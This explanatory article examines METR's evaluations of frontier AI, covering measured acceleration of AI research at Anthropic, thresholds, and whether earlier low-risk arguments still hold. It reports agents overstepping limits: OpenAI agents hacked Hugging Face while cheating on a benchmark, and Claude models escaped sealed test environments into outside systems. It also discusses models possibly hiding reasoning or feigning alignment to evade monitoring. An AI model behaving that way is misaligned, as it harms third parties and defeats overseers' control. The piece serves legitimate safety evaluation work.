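METR warned in 2025 that a breakthrough or an unusual increase in computing power could break the trend. It is now confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes roughly four-fifths of the speed-up in October to help from AI, and thinks other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. The trend therefore seems to have broken mainly through the mechanism that METR's research threat model describes.

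Newsroom America described the study as claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. This is close to METR's central estimate, but the doubling applies to well-defined tasks, and METR does not credit all of it to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit.

The doubling is uncertain, and METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then.

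METR's threshold, by comparison, is a more than tenfold speed-up for researchers. By Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a doubled pace would mean that researchers were about 3.5 times faster. A tripled pace, the top of METR's range, would mean about 7.4 times faster, even if AI caused all of the increase. So Anthropic had probably not reached the tenfold threshold by October, but the most pessimistic reading is uncomfortably close to it.

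In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, that would be above the threshold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally faster. Greenblatt's rule also casts doubt on the answers, since it implies that researchers working 12 times as fast would have nearly quadrupled the pace of progress, which is above METR's range.

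The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a step up with Claude Mythos. That argument fails once METR adds the unreleased models. Anthropic estimated the speed-up in progress at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in its card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

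METR saw no significant bottleneck to continued acceleration over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the findings strongly support the view that AI will soon automate AI research. He sees only moderate support for the claim that progress would then keep accelerating by itself, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could later slow it. METR's definition of the research threat covers both possibilities.

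METR's criticism of Anthropic also shows a weakness in using a single high threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. An evaluator who checks only whether a model is below a tenfold speed-up could make the same mistake, because even a doubled pace leaves less time to test each new model and prepare for the next.

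### New tools and permissions

Agents now do far more work inside AI companies than they did when METR tested GPT-5. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, and one researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth. Agents probably need access to more code, data and computers to do this much work, though these figures don't measure access directly.

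Agents have also reached systems they weren't meant to access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were meant to be sealed, then got into outside organisations' systems. METR examined the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research and began investigating Anthropic's.

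These incidents make "affordances", one of the conditions on METR's 2025 conclusion, harder to check. A developer can list the permissions it has granted, but the agents in these incidents went beyond theirs. An evaluator who assumes that a model can use only what its developer allows will underestimate what the model can affect. The incidents do not contradict METR's conclusion about GPT-5, but they undermine any argument about newer models that relies on those models staying inside a test environment.

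The Frontier Risk Report had already treated opportunity separately from ability. The same agents would pose less risk with less access, so to assess risk, an evaluator needs to know what the agents can access as well as what they are able to do.

### Hidden reasoning

METR can no longer rule out that current models hide dangerous reasoning as well as it could for GPT-5, though it has not shown that they do. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR described misconduct that was fairly easy to see, and credited this partly to OpenAI not training against the chain of thought, since such training would give the model a reason to conceal its intentions. OpenAI had also monitored its internal use of the model extensively and told METR about the incidents it found.

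If a later model misbehaves much less, its developer may have fixed the problem, or training may have taught the model to avoid getting caught. Alignment tests may not show which happened because, as Cotra notes, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught a model to do well on those tests. METR would need to know how the company responded to each incident, and whether its training had removed the warning signs without removing their cause.

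### False assurances

OpenAI told METR that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve GPT-5, and later tests fit that statement. When METR re-measured the model in January 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon rose by 55%, far less than the increase needed to undermine the argument. These tests do not check OpenAI's statements about how it trained the model, which only OpenAI's records and staff could confirm.

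Outsiders can come to doubt a company's judgement, as happened with Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years of progress in one, and planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, quoted by thezvi, took METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

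This does not show that Anthropic's statement was dishonest. Researchers at both Anthropic and METR were uncertain how to interpret the evidence, and METR's team had some internal disagreements. But METR took eleven weeks with internal data to form its view, so three weeks of testing and a written checklist would probably not have exposed the problem.

Even with that access, METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow and said that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests for data. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who said the public report "is missing too much". Readers now have to trust METR's account of what it saw at Anthropic, as they once had to trust OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.

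### Was METR right about GPT-5?

None of these later problems shows that METR was wrong in August 2025. GPT-5 has not changed, and METR has since tested it on a problem much closer to real AI research. In July 2026, METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. People have worked on it for years and have found most of the easy improvements. Some of its results, including Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, are now also used to train larger models.

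To value an agent's work in terms of human research, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers implied that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that amount.

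Each of the six runs began from a March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Agents could test ideas continuously on four clusters of H100 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the agents' expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000.

GPT-5 made no real progress. It seemed to at first because METR recorded the best time each agent had reached so far. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries enough changes will eventually get a fast time by luck. When METR ran GPT-5's final version again, it was no faster than the starting point. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, failed in the same way. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. At $2,500 for each 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%, or roughly one second.

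This supports METR's verdict on research automation better than another time horizon measurement would, because nobody had set up the problem to suit an AI agent. A model that can't make a small training program 1% faster by itself is very far from replacing most of a research team. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on this problem, the model should have looked more capable than it was, but it still failed.

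The test is limited evidence, partly because it used a single problem. METR also thought its setup was inefficient, although it did not expect a better one to increase the agents' largest gains much. GPT-5 started from a record set seven months after its release, and if other AI agents had already contributed improvements by then, fewer would have been left for it to find. The agents worked alone, so the test does not measure how much GPT-5 could help a human researcher. Nor does it cover sabotage or rogue replication, for which the argument still relies on how far GPT-5's abilities fall short of what those would require.

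The evidence suggests that METR's conclusion about GPT-5 is right. The model remained far below the 40-hour level after the revisions and stress tests, and the NanoGPT result also supports the conclusion. The public also used GPT-5 for more than a year, and anyone who found a large hidden ability in that time would have benefited from it.

### Can the same argument clear current models?

METR still reaches low-risk conclusions about newer models, but it can no longer support them by measuring a large gap. In its evaluation of Sol, METR said it focused on ability because it still thought ability limited the risk of catastrophic loss of control more than alignment did. It concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it had to base this on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead of its own time-horizon measurements. The findings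 at Anthropic have since made the trend weaker evidence.

An evaluator could try to base the argument on models' lack of judgement instead. Models failed to design a useful evaluation in METR's November tests and made only small gains on NanoGPT. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If research needs those contributions, models without judgement cannot automate it.

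There is no agreed scale for judgement and no estimate of how much of it would be dangerous, so an evaluator cannot say how far a model is below a dangerous level or how long it will stay there. A company could also use agents for everything except judgement. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, yet the company is progressing about twice as fast as before. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

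The case is also out of date for rogue replication and sabotage. The Frontier Risk Report covers only the month up to March 16, 2026, and METR's later assessment at Anthropic was about research acceleration. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case about misalignment, but called their review "relatively lightweight". METR also lists a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic.

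The fourth conclusion about GPT-5, which also covered slightly better models, would be the hardest to repeat. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead. According to Mother Jones, she wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones also reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect such risks to be a few years away. When informed people disagree this much about the next twelve months, a six-month forecast can't support that conclusion as it did in 2025.

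### What METR asks for now

When METR reported on its GPT-5 evaluation in 2025, it warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. It now recommends that developers provide evidence on three questions about the AI they use internally, according to METR's page on risk assessment:

- **Alignment:** What do a company's internal incidents reveal about its models' aims, and could training have suppressed signs of something worse?
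- **Control:** Could the company's agents do serious harm without getting caught?
- **AI R&D acceleration:** How much is automation speeding up the growth of the company's AI capabilities?

The questions correspond closely to the ways the older argument can fail. Evidence on alignment matters when an evaluator cannot trust clean reasoning traces. Evidence on control matters when models are capable enough to cause harm and have access to systems where they could cause it. Direct evidence of acceleration lets an evaluator measure the effect that time horizons were supposed to predict. Together, these kinds of evidence allow an evaluator to argue that a capable model is safe, which the GPT-5 argument could not do because it depended on the model lacking dangerous abilities.

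Answering these questions takes more than access to a model. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The assessment at Anthropic, an example of the work on acceleration, combined benchmark scores, data on computing power and staffing, surveys and interviews, because any one of these could be misleading by itself.

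The developer still has to agree to all this. Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). That expertise includes being able to notice when an evaluation has failed, for example because a model was pretending to be aligned. Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's access to AI companies depends on company policy.

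OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Its November figures on research tasks show what such a report could contain, and are more detailed than anything it published in August 2025 about GPT-5's effect on its own research. OpenAI says they give a broader but still partial picture. Because OpenAI produced the figures, an evaluator using them to judge danger would still need to check how it estimated the length of each task and whether the agent had succeeded.
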